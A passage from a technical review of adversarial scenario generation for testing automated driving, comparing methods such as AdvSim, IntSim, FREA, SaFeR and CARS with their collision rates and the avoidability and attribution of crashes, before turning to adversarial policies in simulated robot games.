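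The score J adds a penalty for collisions to a measure of how far the system's planned path departs from the human driver's. Wang and colleagues also tried a simpler score, the smallest distance between the two vehicles. On the strongest of their systems, the simpler score produced collisions in 13.5% of scenes, compared with 32.0% for J. One likely reason is that some of the collisions involved road users whose paths the program hadn't altered, and bringing the altered vehicle closer doesn't make those collisions more likely.

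The program uses *Bayesian optimisation* to find a good δ. It tries 20 changes and fits a statistical model that predicts the scores of untried changes and the uncertainty of each prediction. It then repeatedly tries the change with the best optimistic prediction and updates the model. It stops after 75 tries and keeps the worst outcome for the car. The program replaces each candidate with the nearest path that passed the earlier checks, to keep the search within the limits.

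### Four systems and their collision rates

Wang and colleagues tested four systems. IL learned to copy human paths directly from LiDAR and a map. The Neural Motion Planner (NMP) scores possible positions for the car, PLT combines learned and hand-designed scoring rules, and P3 predicts which areas other road users will occupy. The table shows the share of scenes with a collision within five seconds. For each system, the last column covers scenes that the program had altered to make one of the other three fail.

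| System | Unaltered scenes | Altered against this system | Altered against the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| IL | 20.4% | 25.2% | 21.2% to 26.4% |
| NMP | 14.5% | 42.2% | 17.1% to 24.2% |
| PLT | 12.1% | 31.6% | 9.5% to 22.2% |
| P3 | 8.5% | 32.0% | 6.8% to 14.0% |

The average rose from 13.9% to 32.8%, or 2.4 times. (The paper's text puts the increase at over 200%, but it is 136%.)

These numbers are hard to use for choosing a system because the ranking changes with the test. P3 collides least in the unaltered scenes and IL most, but when each system faces an attack aimed at it, IL collides least. P3 again collides least in the last column, which covers scenes altered to defeat IL, and it collides slightly less there than in the original scenes. The attacks on P3 found weaknesses specific to P3, whereas IL already collided so often that the search could add fewer collisions.

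For P3, about 278 of the 409 altered scenes ended without a collision. In the examples that Wang and colleagues show, P3 changes lane to pass an altered bus, pulls over when a vehicle occupies its lane, or stays stopped while pedestrians use a crossing. These are good responses, but they don't prove that the scenes are safe, because seventy-five tries with one altered vehicle may have missed a dangerous path.

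Altering more vehicles did little to increase collisions. P3's collision rate fell from 33.5% with two altered vehicles to 26.9% with five. Wang and colleagues suspect that good combinations of changes are harder to find when more vehicles are involved. P3's predictions of other road users still got steadily worse.

### When the path can't respond

AdvSim's test is open-loop. The system receives one second of LiDAR data and produces a single five-second plan. The car follows that plan to the end, while the other road users follow theirs.

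This causes some collisions that wouldn't happen on a road. A real car revises its plan many times a second. Here the plan is never revised, which probably explains much of the 13.9% collision rate in scenes that the human drivers had got through safely. The other road users can't adjust their movements either. In one altered scene, P3 changes lane to avoid a reversing bus, and a vehicle hits P3 from behind when an attentive driver might have braked.

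Tests with fixed paths also miss some collisions. If the car slows early, a vehicle on a fixed path may cross safely ahead of it, whereas a human driver in a hurry might have slowed too and still pulled out in front of it.

*KG-ASG* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) lists results for several attack methods against a car that repeats its recorded path and a car driven by a trained policy. One method, CAT, samples possible paths for a nearby vehicle and picks the one most likely to cause a collision. It hit the recorded car in 91% of scenes and the policy-driven car in 30%. The rate for Nie and colleagues' method fell from 76% to 28%. Most of these figures come from earlier papers with slightly different set-ups, so small gaps between methods mean little, but drops of nearly 50 points or more are large enough to be meaningful. CAT's 91% mostly measures its ability to hit a car that doesn't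 brake to avoid it.

If the car escapes, the attack program plans the next attack around the path the car actually drove. For example, it delays the threat if the car stopped early, or uses a vehicle to block the side the car swerved toward. Over 500 scenes, up to five rounds of this raised the collision rate from 39% to 53% for one driving program and by 7 or 8 percentage points for two others. However, the attack program adapts only between runs.

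### IntSim separates the goal from the motion

An attacker that adapts during the run needs a new path every fraction of a second, and it should still drive like a person. IntSim, the method in *Safety-Critical Traffic Simulation with Adversarial Transfer of Driving Intentions* (Huang, Gao and colleagues, 2025), first computes where the attacker should head, then uses a model of human driving to generate the path there.

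The program estimates where the automated car will go from its earlier runs in ordinary traffic, which keeps the test black-box. It then looks for an attacking path that

maximises the average of log p(a) + λ log p(j), with the two vehicles within a distance d of each other at some moment.

Here a is the attacker's acceleration and j is its jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. The function p describes how common such values are in real driving, and λ sets the weight of the second term. Further constraints keep the attacker on the road and limit its speed, acceleration and turning.

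This method closely resembles adaptive stress testing, which also searches for the most likely way to reach a failure. But p only models how smoothly people drive, so a gentle drift across two lanes into another car scores well even though hardly anyone would do it.

IntSim then keeps only the path's endpoint. A neural network trained on recorded traffic takes that endpoint as a goal and generates the attacker's motion toward it. A second network moves the remaining vehicles, which react to the attacker and to the automated car. The program repeats this process during the run, so the attacker's goal can change if the automated car brakes.

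Huang and colleagues tested IntSim on two public collections of recorded traffic, nuScenes and Waymo's. They compared it with CAT and an older method, STRIVE, which searches for collisions inside a learned traffic model.

| Recordings | Car under attack | No attack | Older method | IntSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | Repeats its recorded path | 0% | 38.2% (STRIVE) | 40.6% |
| nuScenes | Rule-based planner | 1.6% | 24.0% (STRIVE) | 26.4% |
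| Waymo | Repeats its recorded path | 0% | 89.8% (CAT) | 90.0% |
| Waymo | Trained planner | 19.0% | 36.7% (CAT) | 45.3% |

The Waymo results are the best evidence that reacting helps. CAT and IntSim cause collisions about equally often when the tested car can't respond, but when it can, IntSim causes them in 8.6 percentage points more of the scenes. IntSim's ability to choose new goals may not explain the whole difference, because the two methods differ in other ways too. On nuScenes, IntSim's lead over STRIVE hardly changes when the car can respond.

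The learned motion makes the attack somewhat less effective. On nuScenes, the full method had a collision rate of 40.6%, compared with 45.6% when the attacker drove the optimised path directly. But the direct path would have taken the attacker off the road in 16.0% of scenes, compared with 10.4% for the full method, if it had continued past the collision.

*One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* (2026) instead generates the attacker's path with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a plausible path in small steps. The method steers those steps towards a conflict and regenerates the path at every moment of the run, while the other vehicles follow the Intelligent Driver Model.

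### ScenGE asks a language model for the threat

AdvSim and IntSim can change the path of a vehicle already in the recorded traffic, but they can't add a new hazard, such as a child stepping out from behind a lorry. In *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2025) use a language model to choose such hazards. The AAAI conference published their method, ScenGE, in March 2026.

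The tester types a harmless description, such as a car driving across a corner. A program looks up related material in a library of 27 traffic regulations, 100 driving-test questions and 14 common situations that precede crashes. Using this material, a language model proposes one dangerous road user and specifies its type, position and behaviour, along with the road and the traffic lights. The program turns the model's output into code for CARLA, an open-source driving simulator.

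Other traffic then makes the threat worse. CARLA generates ten background vehicles and records their paths, and the program scores how closely each vehicle's movement relates to the automated car and the dangerous road user. It picks the four most relevant vehicles and alters 60% of each path. The changes bring these vehicles closer to the car, which leaves it less room to swerve, and place them where they block its view of the threat. A third term keeps the motion smooth. (The published formula maximises distances that the text wants small, so a minus sign is presumably missing.)

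Liu, Guo and colleagues compared ScenGE with five earlier methods on eight kinds of traffic situation. Each method produced 800 scenes, and three driving policies trained by reinforcement learning drove through them. The table shows the average collision rate and the rates for three of the eight situations.

| Method | Average of all eight | Passing a vehicle | Running a red light | Left turn across traffic |
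|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning to Collide | 40.1% | 79.2% | 31.7% | 32.5% |
| AdvSim | 41.7% | 83.2% | 17.7% | 33.5% |
| Adversarial Trajectory Optimization | 44.0% | 78.2% | 31.7% | 31.5% |
| Carla Scenario Generator | 49.3% | 81.2% | 23.7% | 32.5% |
| ChatScene | 75.1% | 90.7% | 83.3% | 62.0% |
| ScenGE | 82.0% | 89.7% | 82.3% | 74.7% |

The 31.96% gain reported in the abstract is the difference in percentage points between ScenGE and the average of the other five methods. The gain over ChatScene, which also uses a language model, is 6.9 points. When the car had to pass another vehicle, every method caused collisions in at least 78% of scenes, so the policies were probably poor at passing regardless of the method.

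Most of the effect seems to come from the threat the language model proposes, and it is less clear that the background traffic adds much. Altering two vehicles gave a collision rate of 80.3%, four gave 82.0% and six gave 78.1%. Liu, Guo and colleagues suggest that too many strange vehicles make the car cautious. They also tested LMDrive, a driving system built on a language model that takes camera and LiDAR input. Its driving score, out of 100, fell from 87.7 in harmless scenes to 83.7 with the proposed threat alone and 80.4 with the background traffic as well. The last two scores have uncertainties of about 5 points, so the second drop could be due to chance.

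The method also has a weakness that IntSim removes. The altered background vehicles follow scripted paths, so they can't react to the automated car, although it can react to them.

A real car was tested on a closed road in two of the generated scenes, 15 times each. It reacted too late to a pedestrian stepping out from a hidden position in 11 of the 15 runs, and failed to avoid a scooter during a left turn in 9 of 15. These failures show that the danger isn't limited to the CARLA simulator. Thirty licensed drivers who watched videos of the scenes rated them 4.8 out of 5 for plausibility, but a plausible scene can still be very rare.

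### A strong attack or a weak system

A collision rate under attack reflects both the attacker and the car, without separating their effects. Huang and colleagues' experiments show how much the attacker can matter. In one set of nuScenes tests, the target car had no driving software and repeated the same recorded path whatever the attacker did. The collision rate was 1.4% when the attacker had no hostile goal and 40.6% with the full method. It reached 75.9% when the program simply aimed the attacker at a point on the car's expected path, but the attacker's driving was then much less realistic.

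AdvSim's results vary in the same way. Against P3, random search caused collisions in 14.7% of scenes and Bayesian optimisation in 28.5%. (The paper gives 32.0% elsewhere for what looks like the same setting.) Nie and colleagues even turn the strength of the attack into a dial. They train one network to favour collisions and another to favour realism, then mix their parameters θ:

θ = (1 − λ) × θ for realism + λ × θ for collisions.

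Raising λ from 0 towards 1 makes the traffic more aggressive without further training. Any resulting rise in the collision rate is due to the traffic, not to a decline in the car's driving.

Testers can compare two systems by running both through the same scenes, as long as the scenes didn't come from an attack on only one of them. Estimating a crash rate for real roads is much harder, because AdvSim picks the most conflict-prone six seconds of each recording and keeps the worst of 75 attempts to alter them. Correcting for this selection with importance sampling would require knowing how likely each scene is in real traffic and how likely the search was to produce it, and AdvSim provides neither probability.

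A driving system that improves under attack may improve little in ordinary driving. When Wang and colleagues retrained P3 on altered scenes, its collision rate in the altered test scenes fell from 32.0% to 17.7%. In the unaltered scenes it fell from 8.5% to 7.3%, a difference of about five scenes out of 409. Retraining on difficult but unaltered recordings instead lowered the rates to 21.1% in the altered scenes and 7.0% in the unaltered ones.

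## Attackers limited to avoidable and attributable crashes

An attacker can cause a crash that reveals nothing wrong with the car it hits. *ADVFUZZ* (Lu, Tian and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier study in which a program generated 1,109 simulated crashes in 240 hours. People diagnosed the crashes by hand and found that the other cars had caused every one.

Lu and colleagues' own method, AdvFuzz, gives the attackers rules of conduct. Each attacker locates the automated car and then keeps its speed, speeds up, slows down or changes lane. If the automated car is ahead in the next lane, the attacker overtakes it, which makes a collision from behind less likely. Before changing lanes, the attacker drives straight for a while so that it doesn't swerve without warning. Liability rules then filter out any collisions that the attackers still cause. In 12-hour tests of the open-source driving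 system Apollo, the tested car caused 87% of the violations (collisions and broken traffic rules combined), more than seven times its share with the other methods.

The complaint about useless crashes combines three requirements. A crash is *avoidable*, and its scenario feasible, if the system under test could have prevented it with some available action. An attack is *plausible* if a real driver might behave that way. A crash is an *attributable failure* if the system under test is responsible for it under a stated standard. Each requirement needs its own test because a crash can meet one and fail the others.

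### FREA keeps an escape route open

AdvSim kept crashes avoidable by leaving the human driver's original route clear. *FREA* (Chen, Lei and colleagues, 2024) uses a more general idea, the car's *largest feasible region*, which is the set of all situations from which some way of driving would avoid a collision. The attacker may push the car to the edge of this region but not out of it.

To define the region, they give every instant a danger value h. It is 18 if another vehicle is within 0.1 metres of the car and −1 otherwise. The value of a situation s is

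V(s) = the minimum over all driving policies of the maximum of h(sₜ) over all future times t.

For any one policy, the maximum is 18 if the car ever touches another vehicle and −1 if it never does. V(s) is the minimum of these values over all policies, so it is −1 if some policy avoids a collision and 18 if none does. The feasible region contains every situation with V(s) ≤ 0.

Nobody can try every policy, so a neural network estimates V from data recorded in the CARLA simulator. Chen and colleagues collected 100,000 interactions from each of two driving programs in ordinary traffic, and another 100,000 from one of them under attack.

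A second network estimates Q(s, a), the danger that follows from taking action a in situation s. Its training target is

(1 − γ) × h(s) + γ × max{h(s), V(s′)},

where s′ is the next situation and γ is 0.98. A collision thus raises the danger value of the action just before it, then of the action before that, and so on. V(s) should equal the lowest Q(s, a) that any action offers, but the data contain only the actions that the driving programs took. The program therefore fits V with a lopsided error, which counts nine times as much when V is too high as when it is too low. This pulls V towards the safest recorded actions.

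It doesn't pull V all the way. Suppose that in one situation every recorded action has a Q of either −1 or 18, and that a share p of them are safe. The fitted V is zero or lower only if

0.9 × p × 1 ≥ 0.1 × (1 − p) × 18,

which means that at least two thirds of the recorded actions must be safe. The network can therefore call a situation hopeless even if the recorded car escaped from it half the time. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the region changes with the training settings, and they blame the limited amount of data.

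The region then enters the attacker's training. The attacker earns reward for approaching a point on the automated car's route where the two could meet, with a bonus for reaching it and a penalty for hitting other traffic. It earns nothing for hitting the automated car. Training strengthens actions according to their *advantage*, a measure of how much better an action turned out than expected:

- If V ≤ 0 both before and after the action, the advantage is based on the attack reward.
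- Otherwise, it is based on how far the action lowered V.

(In the second case, the formula as printed favours actions that raise V, so a minus sign is presumably missing.) The attacker learns to pressure the car while it can still avoid a crash and to back off once it can't.

Chen and colleagues compared this limited attacker with one that had no such limit and one that was penalized whenever the car left the region. The table shows the results on two CARLA maps for a driving program that had no collisions in ordinary simulated traffic.

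| Attacker | Collision rate, Town05 | Collision rate, Town02 | Distance between the cars when escape became impossible, Town05 | Same distance, Town02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 37.5% | 30.0% | 10.6 m | 12.4 m |
| Penalty | 11.3% | 24.3% | 9.1 m | 9.2 m |
| FREA | 5.0% | 5.7% | 6.3 m | 4.9 m |

The distances cover only runs that ended in a collision, and a shorter distance means that escape remained possible for longer. But the learned region used to train the attacker also determines when escape became impossible, so its errors affect the distances, a problem the collision rates don't have. FREA's attackers also produced more near misses than ordinary traffic did, which suggests that the low collision rates weren't simply the result of timid attackers.

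The limit also made the test results depend less on which car the attacker had trained against. In Town05, the unlimited attacker hit the tested car in 36% of runs after training against that car and in 26% after training against another. FREA's attacker hit it in 4% and 5% of runs, respectively.

FREA guarantees nothing about how the attacker drives. In some runs, an attacker crossed a solid yellow line, and in another it missed the automated car and reversed to try again. The automated car could have avoided both maneuvers, but few drivers would reverse to attempt a crash again.

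### SaFeR chooses among likely moves

*SaFeR* (Cui, Liang and colleagues, 2026) applies the feasible region to each move of an attacker that drives more like a person. A model trained on Waymo's recorded traffic rates how likely each of 3,969 possible moves is, where a move combines an acceleration with a rate of turning. Twice a second, the program takes the 20 most likely moves and picks the one that brings the attacker closest to the automated car without forcing the car out of its feasible region. If all 20 would force the car out, the program picks the least dangerous one.

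Cui and colleagues tested each attack twice on 1,000 Waymo scenes. In the first test, the car repeated its recorded path, which showed whether the attack threatened it at all. In the second, a driving program called DiffusionPlanner controlled the car. The *solution rate* is the share of scenes that DiffusionPlanner got through safely.

| Method | Collisions with a car repeating its path | Solution rate |
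|---|---|---|
| Adv-BMT | 91.5% | 32.4% |
| Safe-Sim | 61.6% | 54.9% |
| FREA | 53.6% | 71.9% |
| SaFeR without the feasible region | 82.7% | 52.7% |
| SaFeR | 76.1% | 86.5% |

SaFeR threatened the car more often than FREA did, and also left the planner a way out more often. The feasible-region limit contributed to this result, since removing it lowered the solution rate by 34 points.

If DiffusionPlanner gets through a scene, the scene must have been avoidable, but if it crashes, the crash may or may not have been avoidable. Someone testing DiffusionPlanner would most want to examine the 13.5% of scenes it failed, and the solution rate provides no evidence that a better driver would have survived them. The network also learned the feasible region partly from data that DiffusionPlanner supplied, which may have favoured the planner.

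### ScenePilot calculates the physical limit

*ScenePilot* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) criticizes FREA's region for depending on the car's own driving policy. This is a reasonable criticism of the estimated region, because a network trained on two driving programs can't learn about escapes that neither ever used. The region's definition doesn't depend on the car's policy, since V takes the minimum over all policies.

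ScenePilot instead calculates what is physically possible from speeds and braking limits. Let the rear car travel at v_r and brake at up to a_r, and the front car travel at v_f and brake at up to a_f. If both brake at once as hard as they can, the smallest safe gap is, according to Ruan and colleagues, the larger of

v_r² / (2a_r) − v_f² / (2a_f) and (v_r − v_f)² / (2(a_r − a_f)).

The first expression compares the stopping distances. The second calculates how far the gap shrinks before the speeds match. If the actual gap is too small, the program calculates how far the car could move sideways before contact and combines braking and steering into a feasibility score.

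The second expression is correct only if the speeds match while both cars are still moving. Suppose the rear car travels at 30 m/s and can brake at 8 m/s², and the front car travels at 20 m/s and can brake at 7 m/s². The second expression gives 50 metres, but the speeds would match only after 10 seconds, and both cars would have stopped within 4. The first expression gives the correct answer, 28 metres. An attacker that uses the larger figure will hold back at gaps between 28 and 50 metres, where the car could still have stopped in time.

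Another network, which learns during training, estimates how close the tested car is to crashing. The attacker tries to raise this risk while the feasibility score stays above a threshold, and switches to restoring feasibility if the score falls below it. Ruan and colleagues vary the threshold during training so that the attacker learns more than just the most extreme manoeuvres.

Across eight kinds of traffic situation, ScenePilot caused collisions in 89.3% of runs, compared with 83.1% for ChatScene, the next best method. But the three cars under attack received only four numbers: the distance to the next point on their route, their speed, their rate of turning and whether a vehicle was in front. They could not detect a car approaching from the side. In a further test of 100 left-turn cases, ScenePilot caused collisions with CARLA's autopilot in 11% of cases and with two more capable driving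 systems in 15% and 16%. KING, an older method, did so in 9%, 0% and 4%. Many of the crashes in the main test were probably unavoidable for cars with so little information about their surroundings, even if all of them were physically avoidable.

### Recorded speeds and an aggressiveness setting

One way to measure plausibility is to compare the attacker's speeds and accelerations with those of recorded drivers. Cui and colleagues use the *Jensen-Shannon divergence*. If P is the distribution of recorded accelerations, R the distribution of the attacker's and M the average of the two, the divergence is

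½ × Σ P × log₂(P/M) + ½ × Σ R × log₂(R/M).

The divergence is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. If recorded drivers brake hard 1% of the time and the attacker does so 50% of the time, the divergence is 0.28.

On the Waymo scenes, SaFeR had the lowest divergences of the methods compared, 0.161 for speed and 0.499 for acceleration. FREA's were 0.213 and 0.566. Keeping 50 likely moves instead of 20 tripled SaFeR's speed divergence to 0.495 and raised its collision rate only from 76% to 79%. Keeping 10 barely changed plausibility but cut the collision rate to 20%. The results therefore depend heavily on this number, and the best choice could be different for another traffic model.

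Even the best method's divergence of 0.499 is large. A low divergence would also be inconclusive, because the measure doesn't account for when a driver acts. Braking hard at a red light counts the same as braking hard to make the car behind crash. A series of individually likely moves can also be unlikely as a whole. If each of 16 moves in eight seconds is a tenth as likely as the most common alternative, the whole path is 10¹⁶ times less likely than the most common path.

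Testers can also make aggressiveness an explicit setting in a *leader-follower game*, in which one driver commits to a move and the other chooses the best reply. In an invented example, the automated car wants to change lanes in front of the attacker. The attacker can leave the gap open or close it, and it knows that the automated car will give up if the gap closes. Leaving it open costs the attacker a delay, which counts as 1. Closing it carries a risk r, which depends on how far the automated car has already moved over. With an aggressiveness of α, the attacker closes the gap if

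α × 1 > (1 − α) × r.

If r is spread evenly between 0 and 4, lane changes fail 6% of the time at α = 0.2, 25% at α = 0.5 and 75% at α = 0.75, although the automated car drives the same way throughout.

A tester can interpret α directly, unlike the weights of a neural network. The tester can also check plausibility by using recordings to find which values of α describe real drivers. Until someone has done this, a failure at 0.75 shows what the car does when others block it, but not whether it will meet anyone who drives like that.

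### Would a careful driver have crashed?

*Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (Xiao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents CARS, a method that holds its attackers to a legal standard. The standard comes from United Nations Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, which compares the automated car with a careful and competent human driver. Xiao and colleagues count a crash against the system under test if a model of that driver would have avoided it.

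At every step, CARS scores the surrounding vehicles on distance, closing speed and similar features, and selects the most threatening as the attacker. Another vehicle takes over only if it scores highest for five steps in a row, which happened in 12% to 16% of runs. A diffusion model generates the attacker's movements, and reinforcement learning trains it to approach the car, close in from the side and then hit it.

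Xiao and colleagues write that they train the attacker to cause attributable crashes, but the published reward has no term for attribution, so the attacker gets the reward for any collision. They check who was responsible afterwards by replaying each crash with the attacker on the same path and the reference driver in control of the tested car. The reference driver stays on the tested car's path and can only brake. This replay could sort any other attacker's crashes just as well.

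They trained CARS on nuScenes, which has recordings from Boston and Singapore, and used it without retraining on two other datasets, AD4CHE and RounD. As a check, they repeated the replay with a Japanese model of a careful driver and with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. The table shows the share of crashes that each reference would have avoided.

| Recordings | Regulation's driver model | Japanese driver model | Responsibility-Sensitive Safety |
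|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes, city streets | 88.7% | 79.7% | 97.1% |
| AD4CHE, Chinese motorways | 76.4% | 63.8% | 80.9% |
| RounD, German roundabout | 57.5% | 52.0% | 70.7% |

On nuScenes, 362 of the 408 crashes were attributable under the regulation's model. All three references avoided 73.8% of the crashes and none of them avoided 2.2%, so for nearly a quarter, whether the crash counts as avoidable depends on the reference chosen. The rate at the roundabout may be lower partly because the references can't steer. Xiao and colleagues point out that a driver who can only brake has fewer ways to escape a conflict on a curve.

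Of the older methods, Safe-Sim came closest to CARS, with 44.8% of its crashes on nuScenes attributable. Xiao and colleagues describe CARS's rate as about twice that, but Safe-Sim's figure is based on only 29 crashes, 13 of them attributable. The comparison with STRIVE is more reliable, since only 30 of its roughly 410 crashes were attributable.

CARS's attackers also almost always drove within ordinary physical limits. On nuScenes, they exceeded 7 m/s² of acceleration or braking, 3 m/s² of sideways acceleration, or a limit on sudden changes in acceleration in 0.04% of time steps. STRIVE's attackers exceeded at least one of these limits in 36%.

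Xiao and colleagues prove that 88.7% is a lower bound on the share of avoidable crashes, since steering might prevent some that braking cannot. They assume that the attacker would have followed the same path whatever the car did. But the attacker reacts during the original run, so if the tested car had braked earlier, the attacker could have slowed down too and still hit it. The careful driver may therefore avoid a crash in the replay only because the attacker no longer responds.

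The standard also differs from legal blame. If an attacker runs a red light and a careful driver would still have stopped in time, CARS attributes the crash to the automated car. AdvFuzz assigns responsibility to the vehicle that caused the violation, so it could attribute the same crash to the attacker. The CARS standard is more useful to engineers because it identifies crashes that better driving would have prevented, while an insurer would care more about who broke the rules.

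### One cut-in with different verdicts

Suppose the automated car is travelling at 30 m/s when an attacker moves into its lane at 20 m/s and holds that speed, so the gap closes at 10 m/s. Assume the automated car reacts late and crashes whatever the initial gap.

If the car had braked at 8 m/s² with no delay, it would have needed a gap of 10² / (2 × 8) = 6.3 metres to avoid the crash.

For responsibility, the limits are those that Xiao and colleagues use for the regulation's careful driver. This driver reacts after 0.75 seconds, during which the gap shrinks by 7.5 metres. Braking then builds up to 6 m/s² over 0.47 seconds, and the gap shrinks by another 4.5 metres. The closing speed is now 8.6 m/s, and braking it to zero takes 8.6² / (2 × 6), or about 6.1 metres. The driver therefore needs 18.1 metres in total.

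For plausibility, use CARS's limit of 3 m/s² on the attacker's sideways acceleration.

| Gap | Attacker's sideways acceleration | Avoidable | Plausible | Attributable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 1 m/s² | No | Yes | No |
| 12 m | 1 m/s² | Yes | Yes | No |
| 25 m | 1 m/s² | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 25 m | 5 m/s² | Yes | No | Yes |

At 5 metres, steering wouldn't help either, because the car could move only about a metre sideways in the half second before contact. At 12 metres, a car with perfect reactions could have stopped in time, but a careful human could not. That counts as a defect only if the tester expects a machine to react faster than a person. In the last row, the automated car should have coped, but the attacker moved in a way that the limit rules out.

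The verdicts also depend on how the tester applies each requirement. ScenePilot's comparison of stopping distances assumes that the attacker brakes to a standstill. If both cars can brake at 8 m/s², the required gap is (30² − 20²) / 16 = 31 metres, so braking alone would not prevent a crash in any row. The plausibility limit applies only to the attacker's motion, so a smooth cut-in that leaves 5 metres passes even if hardly any driver would attempt it. If traffic rules require a two-second gap, which is 60 metres at this speed, the attacker is to blame in every row.

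### Training on attacks that a car can survive

Developers also use attackers to train driving policies, and an unavoidable crash does more harm in training than in a test. If every action ends in a crash, the situation adds only noise, like the uncritical states in dense reinforcement learning. Mei, Nie and colleagues argue in *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) that the policy may then become overcautious or stop learning. They cite a 2026 paper by Feng and co-authors as finding that training on unsolvable scenes makes cars complete fewer routes and drive less efficiently in normal traffic.

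Chen and colleagues had already tested this on a small scale. They trained the same kind of driving policy in ordinary traffic, against unlimited attackers, and against FREA's attackers, then measured its collision rate.

| Trained in | Ordinary traffic, Town05 | Ordinary traffic, Town02 | FREA's attacks, Town05 | FREA's attacks, Town02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic | 11% | 39% | 39% | 79% |
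| Unlimited attacks | 17% | 40% | 36% | 79% |
| FREA's attacks | 3% | 40% | 31% | 73% |

In Town05, training against unlimited attacks made the policy worse in ordinary traffic, while training against FREA's attacks made it better. In Town02, the choice of attacks made almost no difference in ordinary traffic. The results are averages of ten runs, and a policy that crashes in 40% of ordinary runs drives poorly regardless of how it was trained. The results support Mei and colleagues' argument but don't show how large the effect is.

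Mei and colleagues' own method, AlignADV, selects attacks that the policy can learn from. A rule-based expert driver helps to identify which attacks a car can survive, and training then shifts the attack generator towards those. A second program predicts from the policy's current behaviour how likely the policy is to get through each scene, and chooses scenes that target its weaknesses. The selection changes as the policy improves, so training doesn't waste time on scenes the policy has already mastered. Mei and colleagues report that this cut training steps by up to 40.6%, with fewer collisions and more completed routes in both normal and hostile traffic. But a better driver could probably survive some attacks that the rule-based expert can't.

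ScenePilot's attacks also worked as training material. Ruan and colleagues retrained a policy on them, and its collision rate on new routes fell from 85% to 7%. Retraining on ChatScene's attacks reduced it to 13%. ScenePilot's advantage came mainly from lane changes and left turns across traffic. In the other six situations, the policy trained on ChatScene crashed in about 2% of cases on average, compared with 6% for the one trained on ScenePilot. All the test scenes were hostile, so these results don't show how either policy would drive in ordinary traffic.

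### Real crashes that nobody could avoid

One objection is that these limits leave some real dangers untested. Drivers sometimes swerve into a car from half a metre away, and the crash can hurt its passengers whether or not anyone could have prevented it.

The objection is right about crash rates. An attacker that never creates inescapable situations violates the condition for an unbiased estimate, so the estimated rate omits the crashes those situations cause, however many tests there are.

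Cars can also differ in how they handle an unavoidable crash. In the cut-in with a 5-metre gap, braking immediately at 8 m/s² would have reduced the closing speed at impact from 10 to 4.5 m/s. Since impact energy is proportional to the square of the speed, this removes 80% of the energy. A tester who discards the crash as unavoidable can't distinguish a car that brakes from one that does nothing.

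Whether a crash is avoidable also depends on how far back the tester looks. A car that follows too closely may be unable to avoid a crash once the driver ahead brakes, although it could have kept its distance ten seconds earlier. FREA evaluates the situation at each moment without considering how the car got into it. Its attacker therefore learns to back off from a car that has driven itself into danger, which could hide the kind of fault engineers need to find. Liability rules have a similar weakness. A right-of-way rule, for example, might have excused Autoware's failure to slow for aggressive drivers at Mcity.

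The case for limits is much stronger when testers want to find faults to repair or to train a driving policy. Engineers can do little with 1,109 crashes that other cars caused, and a policy can't learn from a situation in which every action fails. For these purposes, it is safer to sort the crashes after the run, as CARS does, than to prevent the attacker from causing them. Engineers can then work on the attributable crashes first and still use the others to measure impact speeds and check whether the car should have avoided the situation earlier.

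## Opponents trained to beat one particular game player

The rules of a two-player game determine what an attacker may do and who has lost, so testers don't have to decide which attacks are fair. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) staged contests between simulated robots and trained each attacker solely to beat one particular opponent. They call such an attacker an *adversarial policy*. The tested players had learned by *self-play*, which here meant practising against earlier versions of their opponents, and they did well against ordinary opponents.

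### A fixed player becomes part of the environment

Two players who train against each other both face an opponent that keeps changing. The attacker's task is simpler if the tester freezes the other player's policy. Suppose the attacker takes action a in situation s while the tested player takes action b, and the game then moves to situation s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a, b). Let π(b | s) be the fixed probability that the tested player chooses b. For the attacker, the probability of s′ is

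Σ π(b | s) × T(s′ | s, a, b),

where the sum covers all the tested player's actions. The result depends only on s and a, so the attacker can treat its opponent like gravity or a slippery floor, as one more part of the environment. Ordinary reinforcement learning can then train the attacker, which doesn't need to know π because it can learn by playing.

The attacker's advantage can disappear if the tested player changes. Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2022), in *Imitating Opponent to Win*, give the example of a rock-paper-scissors player who always chooses rock. An attacker soon learns to choose paper and wins every game, but then loses every game if the player switches to scissors. Gleave and colleagues still consider an unchanging player realistic, because developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a policy and then stop training it to avoid introducing new faults.

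A trained attacker's win rate is a lower bound on how often an opponent can beat the tested player. If the attacker wins 86% of games, the most effective possible opponent would win at least 86%.

### A blocker that never stands up

Gleave and colleagues used four games. In You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. Kick and Defend simulates a football penalty kick. In Sumo Humans, two humanoid robots each try to stay standing until the other falls, and Sumo Ants is the same game with four-legged robots.

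The tested players had trained for 680 million to 1,360 million time steps. Each attacker was rewarded only for the final result and trained for 20 million steps, which took about eight hours on four processor cores. That is less than 3% of the tested player's training, but Gleave and colleagues report the best attacker from five runs, so it is fairer to count 100 million steps, or 7% to 15%.

In You Shall Not Pass, the ordinary blocker won 47% of games and the attacker won 86%. The attacker dropped to the ground in a contorted position and never stood up, and the runner fell over without being touched.

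Opponents that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and the sumo contests, so strange behaviour alone doesn't explain the attackers' success there. These opponents won as many as 30% to 50% of games in Kick and Defend, which makes the attackers' wins in that game less impressive.

In the sumo game, a player that lies down loses at once, so the humanoid attacker learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One of the three tested players fell over in 88% of matches while trying to tackle it. Attackers won only 62% and 45% of matches against the other two, less than the best ordinary opponents did. Attackers did much worse in the four-legged version. Gleave and colleagues suggest that this is because the tested player observes only 15 numbers describing the attacker's body position, compared with 24 for a humanoid. But a four-legged robot is presumably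 also harder to topple, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the observations.

The win rates also depend on the set-up. Bui and colleagues ran the same attack method and measured a win rate of 56% in You Shall Not Pass, compared with 38% for the ordinary blocker. In Sumo Humans they measured 22% wins and 39% draws. Gleave and colleagues reported different rates, perhaps partly because they counted a fall without contact as a loss, whereas the original rules counted it as a draw.

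### Blinding the runner

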